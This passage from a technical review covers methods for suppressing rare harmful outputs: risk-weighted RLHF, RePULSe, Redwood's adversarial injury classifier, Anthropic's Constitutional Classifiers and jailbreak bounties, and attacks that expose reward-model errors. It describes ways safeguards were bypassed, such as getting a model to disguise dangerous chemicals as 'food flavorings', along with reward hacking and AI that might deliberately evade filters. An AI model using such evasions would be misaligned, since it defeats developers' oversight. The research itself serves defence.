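The weights w(u) average 1 over the range from 0 to 1. Equal weights give the ordinary mean cost, while weights of 10 for u above 0.9 and zero elsewhere give the CVaR, which is the mean cost of the worst tenth of outputs. If the policy is no worse than the original at any u, the constraint guarantees that its weighted average cost is at least κ lower than the original's.

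That condition is essential because the integral includes only improvements. With equal weights and κ = 10, the value used in the experiments, a policy can satisfy the constraint by lowering Q by 10.2 for every u up to 0.99, even if the worst 1 percent of its answers become far more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues say that such deteriorations typically shrink toward zero as training converges, but the constraint alone doesn't prevent them.

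The weights also have the same limit as any other tail weighting. One of the schemes sets w(u) = 2u, which at most doubles the weight of the rarest harm. Severity also stops affecting the update beyond a certain point. The training algorithm uses a fixed list of the policy's cost quantiles and gives an answer credit for each one that its cost does not exceed. A lethal answer whose cost is above every quantile on the list gets no credit, whether it is slightly above the highest one or far above it.

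The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, and included three training runs for each of seven weighting schemes. The original model gave safe answers to 55 percent of test prompts, and Safe RLHF raised this to 93 percent. The table shows four of the schemes. Its last two columns give results on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests not used in training, where GPT-4o-mini compared each answer with Safe RLHF's.

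| Weighting | Safe answers on test prompts | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | More harmful than Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| Mostly one quantile | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| CVaR | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Exponential, rising toward the worst answers | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

Five of the seven schemes produced more safe answers than Safe RLHF. Equal weighting did not, and it roughly matched Safe RLHF on HarmBench. The improvement therefore seems to come from giving the worst outputs more weight rather than from constraining the whole distribution.

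Giving the worst answers more weight can make other answers worse. The CVaR version had a lower tail cost than Safe RLHF but a higher average cost, and the reward model usually scored its answers as less helpful. The exponential version was about as helpful as Safe RLHF. Between 3 and 12 percent of the answers were still unsafe, so these results, like those of the other two studies, concern the averaging of failures that are common enough to sample.

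### Drawing bad answers from a second model

RePULSe addresses the sampling failure as well. Zhao and colleagues begin with a target distribution in which bad answers are common:

target(a) ∝ p(a) × exp(−βr(a)).

Here p(a) is the policy's probability of giving answer a, r(a) is the answer's reward, and β sets how strongly the target is weighted toward low-reward answers. (This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.) Because the formula includes p(a), the target gives more weight, among equally bad answers, to those the policy is more likely to give.

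Suppose the two-answer chatbot gives the lethal answer with a probability of one in a million, and that answer's reward is 3 below the safe answer's. With β = 1, the lethal answer's share of the target is 20 in a million. Setting β = 5 multiplies its probability by e^15, or about 3.3 million, before rescaling, which raises its share to 77 percent. Zhao and colleagues usually got their best results with β between 5 and 30.

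Nobody can sample exactly from this target, because that would require scoring every possible answer. RePULSe therefore trains a second language model, the proposal, to approximate it. Each training step works as follows:

1. The proposal draws several answers to a prompt, and the reward model scores them.
2. Each answer gets the weight p(a) exp(−βr(a)) / q(a), where q(a) is the proposal's probability for it. Dividing by the total makes the weights for a prompt add up to 1.
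3. The weighted answers move the proposal closer to the target.
4. The same weighted answers enter an added loss that lowers their log-probability under the policy.
5. The policy also draws its own answers, and ordinary reinforcement learning updates it on those.

The full loss for the policy is

−(average reward under the policy) + c × (average of log p(a) under the target),

where c sets the strength of the added part. The target stays fixed during each policy update.

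The added loss works on rare answers because its gradient doesn't contain the factor p that slows ordinary training. In the two-answer example, ordinary training pushes the lethal logit down with a strength of about 3p, or 0.000003. The strength of the added loss's push is c times the lethal answer's share of the target, minus a negligible cp. With c = 0.1 and β = 5, this is about 0.077, or about 25,000 times as strong. While that share stays roughly constant, the lethal answer's probability falls exponentially instead of in proportion to 1/t.

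The fast decline ends when the lethal answer's probability falls to about e^(−3β), below which the answer makes up less than half of the target. This threshold is one in 3.3 million for β = 5 and one in ten trillion for β = 10. But a larger β is not always better. At β = 10, an answer that scores 1 point lower than another gets 22,000 times as much extra weight, so the very worst answers leave little room in the target for milder but still dangerous ones.

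Zhao and colleagues first tried a more obvious method, which was to apply ordinary reinforcement learning to the bad samples with their average reward as the baseline. Training then made terrible answers more likely if they were slightly better than that average, and the policy soon learned to give low-reward answers. Lowering the log-probability of all the bad samples avoids this.

### Why the proposal must cover many kinds of failure

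A proposal that produced only one kind of bad answer would be of little use. For example, if half of the target were lethal drug combinations and half were lethal doses, a proposal that produced only combinations would leave the doses uncorrected.

RePULSe therefore trains the proposal to minimize the KL divergence from target to proposal, which penalizes the proposal for leaving out outputs that the target includes. If the proposal never produced doses, this divergence would be infinite, while the divergence from proposal to target would be only ln 2, or about 0.69.

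This only helps with answers that the proposal samples during training, because the divergence is estimated from those samples. If the proposal has never produced a wrong dose, no weight can make it produce one. Zhao and colleagues also saw a simpler training method fail when all of the proposal's samples for a prompt were the same. The method raised the probability of that answer, which made repetition even more likely. They added a term that cancels the update in this case.

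### An exact test with two tokens

Zhao and colleagues first tested RePULSe on a task small enough to calculate the probability of a bad output exactly. DistilGPT2, a small language model, continued "This man is a" with at most two tokens. The reward came from a toxicity classifier, and an output was bad if it included any token from a short list, mostly swear words. The researchers added up the probabilities of all outputs with a listed token, which required running the model about 50,000 times.

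The total almost leveled off under standard reinforcement learning, but with RePULSe it kept falling throughout training and ended much lower, with nearly the same average reward. Near the end, the policy typically produced "member member" or "contributor contributor," and the proposal produced one of those words followed by a vulgar one. The proposal was still sampling bad outputs that the policy almost never produced, which is direct evidence that the method can overcome a sampling failure.

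The policy's repetitive text also shows that this task required little. There was no KL penalty to keep the language natural, and all the bad outputs were easy to recognize. When the researchers added a strong KL penalty, the outputs became varied, and RePULSe still reached a lower probability of bad outputs for a similar average return (reward minus the KL penalty).

### Two larger settings

The other experiments used 20,000 training prompts, some ordinary and some written to provoke harmful answers. Zhao and colleagues counted an answer as bad if its reward fell below a threshold they chose by reading examples.

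| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Maximum answer length | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Usual range of rewards | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| Threshold for a bad answer | −5 | −7 |
| Policy answers in a training batch | 250 | 80 |
| Test answers per trained model | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Training runs per configuration | 10 | 5 |

Each RePULSe step uses one set of answers from the policy and another from the proposal, so it takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary step. To make the comparison fair, the researchers gave the other methods twice as many policy updates. RePULSe still achieved a better trade-off between average return and the rate of bad answers. With the smaller model, the advantage appeared only where bad answers were rarest.

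One of the other methods used the same added loss but drew its bad answers from the policy itself. RePULSe did better than this method, which suggests that drawing bad answers from a separate proposal matters, not just giving them extra weight. Zhao and colleagues regard the risk-averse RLHF of Chaudhary and colleagues as similar to the method that samples from the policy.

They also compared average return over the worst 0.01 percent of answers for the smaller model and the worst 0.3 percent for the larger one, with similar results. They chose those fractions so that the answers would have rewards similar to those below the thresholds. The bad answers in these tests therefore made up very roughly one in 10,000 answers for the smaller model and three in 1,000 for the larger one, far more than one in a million.

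Another test used an automated attack that adds ten tokens to a harmful request and adjusts them over 250 steps to make the model comply. The researchers attacked each trained model with ten requests and drew 1,000 answers to each altered request. An attack succeeded if even one answer fell below the threshold. Fewer attacks succeeded against RePULSe's models, although training had not used such attacks. This is weak evidence of general robustness, because with only ten requests, one more success raises the attack success rate by 10 percentage points.

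### When the proposal has little to learn from

RePULSe worked best when more ordinary training would have brought little improvement. Zhao and colleagues used fairly strong KL penalties to bring the policies close to convergence. With weaker penalties, RePULSe could still beat other methods that made the same number of policy updates, but it did much worse than methods that made twice as many. Zhao and colleagues expect RePULSe to catch up with enough training, but they did not have the resources to test this.

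A well-trained chatbot is a harder case because the proposal can start as a copy of the policy, so at first it also gives the lethal answer only once in a million answers. Training in the smaller setting drew about 200,000 answers from the proposal. With that many draws, the chance of getting even one lethal answer would be 18 percent if the proposal never improved.

The proposal can improve without sampling any of the most harmful answers, because the target gives more weight to any answer with a lower reward. If the proposal first learns to recommend unwise drug combinations, it may reach lethal ones from there. Zhao and colleagues think this gradual signal is why the exponential formula worked better than a target that included only answers below a threshold. But rude or nonsensical answers may score even lower, and then the proposal will learn to produce those. On harmless prompts, the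 trained proposal did tend toward nonsense.

The weights add up to 1 on every prompt, so even when all the sampled answers are good, the added loss lowers the probability of those that scored lowest. If the reward model underrates the correct diagnosis of an uncommon disease, RePULSe can seek out that diagnosis and make the language model less likely to give it.

A capable proposal model would also be dangerous in itself because it is trained to give harmful answers. Zhao and colleagues warn of serious harm if someone released or stole one.

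### What the reward model still misses

None of these methods helps when the reward or cost model misjudges an output. If the reward model scores the lethal answer above the safe one, the lethal answer falls outside the low-reward tail in risk-averse RLHF, and RePULSe's target distribution makes it even rarer. With β = 5, a score 1 point higher divides its relative weight in the target by 148. Methods that use a cost model fail in the same way if that model rates the lethal answer as harmless.

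Most of the reported improvements would not reveal such an error, because the same model supplied the training signal and scored the results. Chaudhary and colleagues used the same sentiment and toxicity classifiers for both purposes, and Zhao and colleagues used the same reward models. A policy that learned to exploit the reward model would look safer in these tests. The word list in the DistilGPT2 experiment and the language models that judged some of the answers in the two 2026 studies did not depend on the reward, but those language models could share the reward model's mistakes.

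## A classifier trained against human adversaries to catch every injury

When a reward model scores the worst outputs as good, giving them more weight doesn't help, but a developer can search for outputs that a model scores incorrectly and train it on them. This is called adversarial training. Much of the research on it concerns image classifiers, but developers also use it for classifiers that block harmful text.

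### Learning with catastrophes

In 2016 Paul Christiano described an idealized version of the problem called learning with catastrophes, where a catastrophe is an event that a developer would not accept even once.

In each episode, an agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 and produces a transcript of what it observed and did. During training, an oracle, such as a human analyst, can label any transcript, even a made-up one, as catastrophic or not. The oracle is too slow to check actions in real use, where a single catastrophe counts as complete failure. The goal is to earn about as much reward as the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision.

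With unlimited access to the oracle, a simple procedure would work. Before each real episode, the developer runs the agent in every possible environment. If any run ends in catastrophe, the developer adds its transcript to the training data with a reward of −1 and starts the search again. The process must end for a competent learner, because the number of added transcripts can't exceed the time needed to learn the best catastrophe-free policy plus the number of episodes.

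This procedure removes all three kinds of failure. The search doesn't depend on how often a bad output occurs, the oracle is assumed to judge correctly, and a single remaining catastrophe restarts the process, so averaging can't hide it. But the search is too large to run. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a patient's 100-token question could take about 10^470 forms.

Christiano's practical substitute is a second agent, the adversary, which plays the part of the environment. The two agents alternate moves, and the adversary wins if the oracle labels the transcript catastrophic. A win adds the transcript to the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and to the adversary's with +1. A loss gives the adversary −1. The agent moves on to a real episode only after the adversary has lost N games in a row. Those losses could mean the agent is safe, or only that the adversary keeps trying the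 same few strategies. Christiano did not expect the method to work on its own.

Another assumption in the model is that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. One reader objected that this is a strong assumption, because if the environment can do anything and the oracle judges only outcomes, some environment will cause a catastrophe no matter how the agent acts. For example, if the oracle labels every conversation that ends with a patient's death as catastrophic, no chatbot could pass, because a patient may take a dangerous combination of drugs despite a clear warning.

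The assumption is reasonable only if the environment has limits or the oracle judges the agent's decisions. Christiano's definition partly answers the objection, because it requires a catastrophically bad decision and plausible observations. But a bad decision can be harder to recognize than a bad outcome. Christiano thought the judge of a very capable AI would have to be a team of humans and AI more competent than the system being trained.

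### Filtering injuries out of stories

Christiano later proposed an experiment to Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) built a system to continue stories without adding any injuries.

The system has two models. A generator with 2.7 billion parameters, trained on fan fiction, reads three sentences of a story and writes the next one. A much smaller classifier then estimates the probability that the new sentence contains an injury. If the estimate is above a threshold, the system discards the sentence and draws another, up to 100 times. The classifier only filters sentences here, but Ziegler and colleagues suggest that its score could also serve as a critic for training the generator when repeated drawing would be too slow.

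A sentence counted as injurious if, on its most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a person or animal or showed that an earlier one was worse than expected. The injury had to be at least as bad as a cut or bruise, and illness and death also counted. The choice of injuries was arbitrary, but contractors without special training could recognize them and so act as the oracle.

The researchers trained the first classifier on 166,210 labeled passages. About 10 percent of these were injurious, compared with 2.4 percent of ordinary passages. To find more injurious examples, they searched for word combinations that suggested injury, such as "sliced" near a word for a weapon with no mention of food.

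### Three rounds of attacks

In the first round, contractors wrote their own passages on a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit a passage that scored below 0.05 if they believed it was injurious. In the second round, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased these passages, and the researchers kept the versions that the classifier still accepted.

For the third round, the researchers gave the contractors a rewriting tool. The contractors usually started with an ordinary injurious passage and tried to disguise the injury. Clicking on a word brought up plausible replacements, sorted by how much each lowered the classifier's score. The tool also used the classifier's gradient to highlight the words that affected the score most.

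| Source of attack passages | Number used in training | Share that labelers called injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Written by contractors | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrased by GPT-3 | 12,514 | 21% |
| Rewritten with the tool | 4,904 | 62% |

After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on all the data so far, including the attack passages that labelers had found harmless. To keep the comparison fair, they removed one ordinary passage for each attack passage they added. About 11 percent of the final classifier's training passages came from attacks.

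Ziegler and colleagues let contractors write sentences that the generator would almost never produce, because a future AI might deliberately try to get past its filter. Weaknesses that an ordinary generator never triggers would then matter.

### What a strict threshold costs

A lower threshold lets fewer injuries through but discards more harmless sentences. To set the threshold, the researchers had people compare filtered sentences with unfiltered ones. A preference rate of 50 percent would mean no loss of quality. They chose the lowest threshold at which the bottom of the 95 percent confidence interval for this rate stayed above 48 percent.

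The resulting thresholds were between 0.0017 and 0.0021, so the system discarded any sentence that the classifier estimated had more than about a one-in-500 chance of injury. At these thresholds, the classifiers rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, and the filter discarded 50 to 60 percent of the generator's proposals. Even so, people preferred the filtered sentences in 49.2 to 49.6 percent of comparisons.

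The filter could be strict with little downside because a story can continue in many ways. When it discards a good sentence, the generator soon writes another, and the system needed only about two or three draws on average. Medical questions have fewer good answers. If a medical chatbot's filter rejects the correct diagnosis of an uncommon disease, another draw is unlikely to be as good. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that much of their system's reliability may come from the task.

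### Ordinary stories and deliberate attacks

The researchers tested each classifier on 100,033 ordinary passages, of which 2,447 were injurious. The last column gives estimates, with 95 percent confidence intervals, of how many injuries would remain in 100,000 filtered sentences.

| Training data | Injuries missed | Harmless sentences rejected | Injuries left per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary passages only | 2 | 25.5% | 3.0 (0 to 7.0) |
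| Plus contractors' passages | 3 | 27.0% | 4.9 (0 to 10.0) |
| Plus paraphrases | 2 | 27.8% | 3.4 (0 to 8.0) |
| Plus tool rewrites | 2 | 24.5% | 2.2 (0 to 5.6) |

The estimate gives extra weight to story openings for which the classifier rejects most continuations. Those openings rarely appear among accepted sentences in the test, but the finished system has to continue them too.

The first classifier had already cut the rate of injuries about 800-fold, from 2.4 percent to 0.003 percent, and adversarial training made no measurable difference to that. It did slow down the attackers. The final version of the paper by Ziegler and colleagues gives the average time that contractors needed to find a new failure:

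| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 13 minutes | 20 minutes |
| After all three rounds | 26 minutes | 44 minutes |

The test on ordinary passages was too small to detect a similar improvement. If adversarial training had halved the true error rate, from two expected misses to one, the final classifier would still have had a 26 percent chance of missing two or more injuries. Most of the misses were also debatable. The four classifiers missed only four different sentences between them, and the researchers considered just one clearly injurious. Another was a remark that a man hadn't looked so good the last time, which could have meant he was drunk.

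The two tests also measure different things. With the first classifier, the filtered generator would produce a missed injury about once in 33,000 sentences. A contractor could find one in 13 minutes, because the contractor was looking for it and could write text that the generator never would. The classifier would evidently accept a great many injurious passages that the generator seldom wrote. The doubled search time suggests that such passages became harder to find, but it can't be converted into a probability of failure in ordinary use.

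So neither test can show that a system is safe enough for very wide use. A billion filtered sentences would contain 22,000 injuries at the final classifier's estimated rate, with a confidence interval of zero to 56,000. Ziegler and colleagues think even that interval is probably too narrow, and suggest that methods for estimating rare events could give a better estimate.

The final classifier also caught many of the passages that had fooled earlier ones. Most passages that fooled it fooled the earlier classifiers too, so adversarial training had not introduced many new weaknesses. The remaining failures also seemed milder. In samples of ten attacks on each classifier, rated by only one researcher, the worst attack on the first classifier described a character who had lost a hand, while the worst on the final one only implied that someone's father had died.

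### What Redwood withdrew

Redwood's researchers later published a more critical assessment of the project. They had wanted a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury, and they said they had fallen well short. Random sampling still found failures, adversarial training had not reduced their rate, and severe failures remained. The researchers regretted that the positive tone of their original announcement had given a misleading impression of their progress, and they added a note to it. They did not consider the project a clear negative result, because poor training choices could explain the outcome.

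The paper's first version reported that the rewriting tool sped up the search for failures tenfold, based on one contractor who found a single failure in three and a half hours without it. In the final version's larger test, the speedup was 1.5-fold against the first classifier and 1.7-fold against the last.

After the paper came out, one of the researchers used the tool to write a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The passage also included unrelated words about patrol boats and spying. The classifier gave it a 0.1 percent probability of injury, low enough to pass the strict threshold. The researcher found this failure in about 40 minutes.

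A reader reported that GPT-3 recognized the death when asked to go through the passage step by step. The researchers replied that this was unsurprising, because they had designed the passage to fool their own classifier. A fair test would use the same tool to attack GPT-3.

They also found that the classifier had barely learned from the attacks. At a threshold of 0.5, it labeled more than 99 percent of held-out tool rewrites harmless, although people had labeled most such rewrites injurious. They thought the model was too small to learn much from about 6,000 examples.

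Contractors were also instructed to get the lowest score they could, which led them to write borderline injuries, so the classifier saw few severe ones. The researchers updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the tool, and many contractors reused the same simple tactics. The researchers suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning to recognize those tactics. If they were right, the doubled search times are poor evidence that the classifier protects against new tactics.

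The researchers concluded that they had also chosen the wrong kind of task. A classifier can miss an injury because it doesn't understand the story, and a larger model would help with that. They were more worried about catastrophes that require skill, such as an AI hacking into its own data center. With the right training, a model capable of that should easily be able to avoid it. The chatbot's lethal drug advice is more like the missed injuries, since ignorance alone can cause it.

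### Safety classifiers since 2025

Anthropic has since applied adversarial training to classifiers that protect its Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes training one classifier to check users' requests and another to check answers as the model writes them. Both were meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model generated most of the training examples from written rules about what to allow. It also received descriptions of known jailbreaks and invented new attacks for the training data. Redwood had tried and failed to train a language model as an attacker.

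With classifiers, the model refused more than 95 percent of jailbreak attempts kept out of training, compared with 14 percent without them. Refusals in ordinary use rose by 0.38 percentage points. In more than 3,000 hours of attacks on an earlier, stricter version, no invited participant got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty produced one universal jailbreak, a method that works on most forbidden questions.

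Attackers also learned to make the model disguise its answers, for example by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings," which looks innocent to a classifier that sees only the answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore had the classifier read each answer together with the request. To save computation, a simple detector built on the model's internal activations checks all traffic and passes about 5.5 percent of it to a larger classifier.

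An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Classifier that reads request and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
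| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final version's vulnerability rate is about a quarter of the previous generation's, but that estimate is based on only one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At the old rate, that many attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12 percent of the time. The result also depends on who is attacking. Nobody in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but experts outside the program did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

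A refusal rate of 0.05 percent is about 500 times lower than the share of harmless sentences that Redwood's filter rejected. But most conversations with Claude have nothing to do with weapons, so a low rate was easier to achieve. These tests also don't measure how many dangerous answers get through in ordinary use.

False alarms remain a problem where harmless and harmful requests are similar. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* notes that scientists studying a disease sometimes have to make the dangerous compounds that cause it. In August 2026, Anthropic cut biology blocks on its Claude Fable 5 model by about 85 percent, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Retraining against a known attack has been easier. After someone reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, a retrained classifier blocked that technique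 in over 99 percent of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*.

Smaller open classifiers still miss many common failures. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a classifier with 0.8 billion parameters. It is trained through the weekly competition set up for *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), in which an open pool of attackers tries to bypass the safeguards. Redwood updated its classifier much less often. On one benchmark, the HaloGuard 2.0 classifier misses 30.1 percent of harmful answers and wrongly flags 4.9 percent of harmless ones.

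Its first version mostly judged the request instead of the answer. Given a safe and an unsafe answer to the same request, it classified both correctly only 13.9 percent of the time. In one attempt to fix this, different language models wrote the safe and unsafe examples. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose to 88 percent, but the average benchmark score barely changed. Lenin and colleagues think this was partly because the classifier had learned to recognize the writers' styles, as Redwood suspected of its own classifier. When they then had the same model write both answers in each pair, the benchmark score rose by about 11 points. Some of the new examples were based on the classifier's errors on the same benchmarks, so it may do worse on unfamiliar text.

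## Finding a reward model's errors and retraining it on them

A developer can also use adversarial training on a reward model before using it to train a policy. The developer searches for answers that the reward model scores wrongly, adds them to the model's training comparisons and retrains it. Redwood paid contractors to find and label failures, which was slow. Two methods from 2025 automate the search without needing a person to label the results.

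### Adv-RM: answers on which two reward models disagree

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called Adv-RM, which trains a language model, the adversary, to write answers that a target reward model scores highly and another reward model scores very low. Reward models trained on similar comparisons tend to give similar scores to familiar answers. The training data don't determine the scores of unfamiliar answers, so a large gap between the two models' scores suggests that at least one model is wrong.

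Let R₁ be the target's score and R₂ the other model's, both rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let T be the average R₁ score of the original chatbot's answers to the same prompt. The adversary's reward is

R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ > T, and R₁ − C otherwise,

where the constant C makes the second case always worse than the first. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of λ from 8 to 12. If λ were 1, the adversary could do well with an answer that both models liked, as long as the target liked it more. A large λ makes a low R₂ score far more valuable than a high R₁ score. Giving the two scores equal weight cut the attack's success rate from 93 to 16 percent in one test, and removing the threshold T cut it to zero.

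A filter then keeps only the answers that score above T and show unusually large disagreement. Each becomes the loser in a new comparison against an ordinary answer with an above-average score. The researchers add about 1,000 of these pairs to the human comparisons, train a new reward model from scratch and attack it again. After two rounds, the attack stopped working.

The automatic labels are correct only when the second reward model is right. If the target reward model scores the correct diagnosis of an uncommon disease highly and the second model doesn't, the adversary may find that answer too, and retraining would teach the target to score it lower.

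### Errors in three leading reward models

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the adversary's answer above another answer that a judge considered better. Four people judged 50 comparisons for each method, and two language models judged a larger set.

| Target | Success according to people | According to DeepSeek-R1 | According to Llama 405B |
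|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Ordinary RLHF run for three times its best training length also produced overrated answers, but people confirmed only 18 to 24 percent of them. These percentages measure how well the adversary searches, not how often the reward models err on a chatbot's normal answers.

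The errors were strange but mostly harmless. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the largest Nemotron to answers without punctuation. Attacks on one model had little or no effect on the others.

Llama 405B confirmed far fewer of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model than people did. Bukharin and colleagues note that adversarial answers may also fool language-model judges. The 70-billion-parameter model is built on a Llama model, so it and Llama 405B may have similar weaknesses.

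### How much longer RLHF ran

The researchers tested retraining with reward models of 8 billion parameters, not with the three large ones. They then used these smaller models to train chatbots of the same size. At different points in training, language-model judges compared how the chatbots answered 128 prompts. The chatbot trained with the Adv-RM reward model stayed better than the original chatbot for two to three times as many steps as the one trained with an ordinary reward model.

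In a separate test that used a larger reward model in place of human preferences, Adv-RM only slightly raised the best quality reached during training. It mostly delayed the later decline in quality, which helps developers who can't tell exactly when to stop training, but the test measured only average quality.

Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed, rising from 83.3 to 84.0 percent overall and falling from 85.4 to 85.1 percent on the safety questions. Learning to reject gibberish and missing punctuation therefore did not seem to make the reward model better at recognizing harm.

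About 1,000 adversarial examples gave the best results. Using more made the trained chatbot worse, probably because the examples were too similar to one another. Two rounds of Adv-RM tripled the computation, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours.

### REFORM: using the reward model to find its own errors

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes REFORM, a method that uses a single reward model. REFORM starts with a language model that reliably writes either good or bad answers, then uses the reward model's scores to steer the language model toward good answers that score low or bad answers that score high.

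To find overrated bad answers, they train a language model on the human comparisons with the labels reversed, so that it learns to write what people rejected. At each step, the method takes the five tokens t that this model considers most likely and favors those with a high value of

r(prompt, answer so far + t) + α log p(t),

where r is the reward model's score, p(t) is the token's probability and α controls how much fluency counts. The result should still be a bad answer, since a model trained to write bad answers proposed every token, but the reward model scores it highly. To find underrated good answers, the method takes tokens from a well-behaved model and favors those with low scores. Reward models learn to score complete answers, so their scores for unfinished ones are only a rough guide.

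In one example of the reward model underrating a good answer, a user asked how to launch a cyberattack on a financial institution. Both answers in the original comparison gave advice on doing so, and the reward model scored them 3.3 and 2.1. REFORM produced a refusal with odd spelling and capitals, such as "AttaCK," which scored −1.2. The correction adds a comparison in which the refusal is preferred to the rejected answer. But the original comparison stays in the data and still trains the reward model to treat the preferred answer, which also gave attack advice, as good.

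### Why 5 percent of the examples may be enough

REFORM searches for errors only around the 5 percent of training pairs with the lowest loss, the ones the reward model most confidently ranks correctly. Pathmanathan and Huang chose them because their earlier work found that such pairs strongly influence what a reward model learns.

Pairs with a low loss have almost no effect on further training, but a changed version of such a pair can have a large effect. If REFORM changes one answer so that the better answer goes from leading by 5 points to trailing by 2, the strength of the gradient rises from 0.007 to 0.88.

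That explains how a small number of examples could matter, but it doesn't show that these are the best ones to choose. Pathmanathan and Huang don't compare them with a random 5 percent. The selection also favors familiar questions. REFORM won't search for errors about the two drugs if the training data contain no question about them, or contain one that the reward model is unsure about.

On one dataset, the number of pairs grew by 10 percent, from 42,537 to 46,790, because each selected pair can yield both a changed good answer and a changed bad one. Pathmanathan and Huang say they keep only the changed answers that fool the reward model. An increase of almost exactly two pairs per selected pair would mean that nearly all the changed answers fooled it, which is hard to reconcile with their report that the search for overrated bad answers had incomplete coverage.

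### Robustness and accuracy after retraining

For the robustness test, Pathmanathan and Huang used a language model to alter answers from two harmlessness datasets, either by lengthening them or by capitalizing, repeating or misspelling their harmful words. They measured how far the reward model's accuracy fell as a percentage of its accuracy on the unaltered answers. For example, a fall from 63 to 38 percent accuracy is a drop of 40 percent.

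A later workshop version by Pathmanathan and Huang reports an average improvement of 35 to 45 percent across models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. If this means that the drop shrinks by that percentage, retraining would reduce a 40 percent drop to between 22 and 26 percent. The individual results before and after retraining appear only in bar charts. Results for capitalization, however, were slightly worse after retraining.

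The cost in ordinary accuracy was small:

| Dataset | Original reward model | After REFORM |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful–Harmless | 63.28% | 62.69% |
| PKU BeaverTails | 68.75% | 67.01% |

Each test had 512 pairs, so the losses are about three and nine pairs. These figures are for reward models trained from scratch on the old and new data together. On BeaverTails, training the existing reward model further on only the new pairs reduced its accuracy to 51.5 percent, barely better than guessing.

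The robustness test provides little information about dangerous answers because it alters only the preferred answer in each pair. It checks whether a good answer keeps its high score when someone misspells a word in it. With the lethal drug advice, the concern is that a bad answer can get a high score. REFORM also searches for overrated bad answers, but simpler methods, such as random changes, found them about as well. REFORM had a clear advantage only in finding underrated good answers.

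Chatbots trained with the corrected reward model got slightly better harmfulness ratings from a language-model judge. This evidence is more relevant, but it is also an average.

### Errors that all the reward models share

Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can miss an answer if every reward model overrates it. The adversary's objective in fact steers it away from such answers. Suppose that λ is 10, T is 0 and the target scores each of these answers at 0.5:

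| Answer | Second model's score | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | −3 | 30.5 |
| Lethal advice that the second model recognizes | −1 | 10.5 |
| Ordinary good answer | 0.5 | −4.5 |
| Lethal advice that the second model also overrates | 1 | −9.5 |

The adversary learns to write gibberish. Training gives it some incentive to write lethal advice if the second model has learned about the drug interaction. If neither model has, training gives it less incentive to write that advice than to write an ordinary answer.

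Adding more reward models doesn't reveal an error that they all share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that scores alone can't reveal it. The paper treats each model's score as the answer's true quality plus that model's error. If every model overrates an answer by 3 points, the scores are the same as if the answer were 3 points better and the models were right. Distinguishing the two cases requires outside evidence, such as a pharmacist's opinion.

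They also calculate what happens when errors are partly shared. For J judges whose errors have equal variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ,

variance of the average score's error = σ² × (1 + (J − 1)ρ)/J,

expected disagreement = σ² × (J − 1)(1 − ρ)/J.

With four judges, raising the correlation between their errors, ρ, from 0 to 0.9 reduces their expected disagreement by 90 percent and makes the variance of the average's error 3.7 times as large. The judges therefore agree most, and look most reliable, when averaging their scores helps least. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests with real reward models, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

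Disagreement between models still provides some information about common errors. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) trained five preference models to predict which of two answers is better, and compared their average prediction with a language model's choices. The average was wrong on 24.3 percent of all comparisons and on 40.6 percent of the tenth where the models disagreed most. That tenth contained only about a sixth of all the errors.

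Bukharin and colleagues found that disagreement between reward models was almost useless for predicting the quality of ordinary answers, with a correlation of −0.05, while the correlation for the adversary's answers was −0.70. This supports using disagreement to find extreme failures, but every reward model may score a lethal answer in normal medical prose as if it were ordinary.

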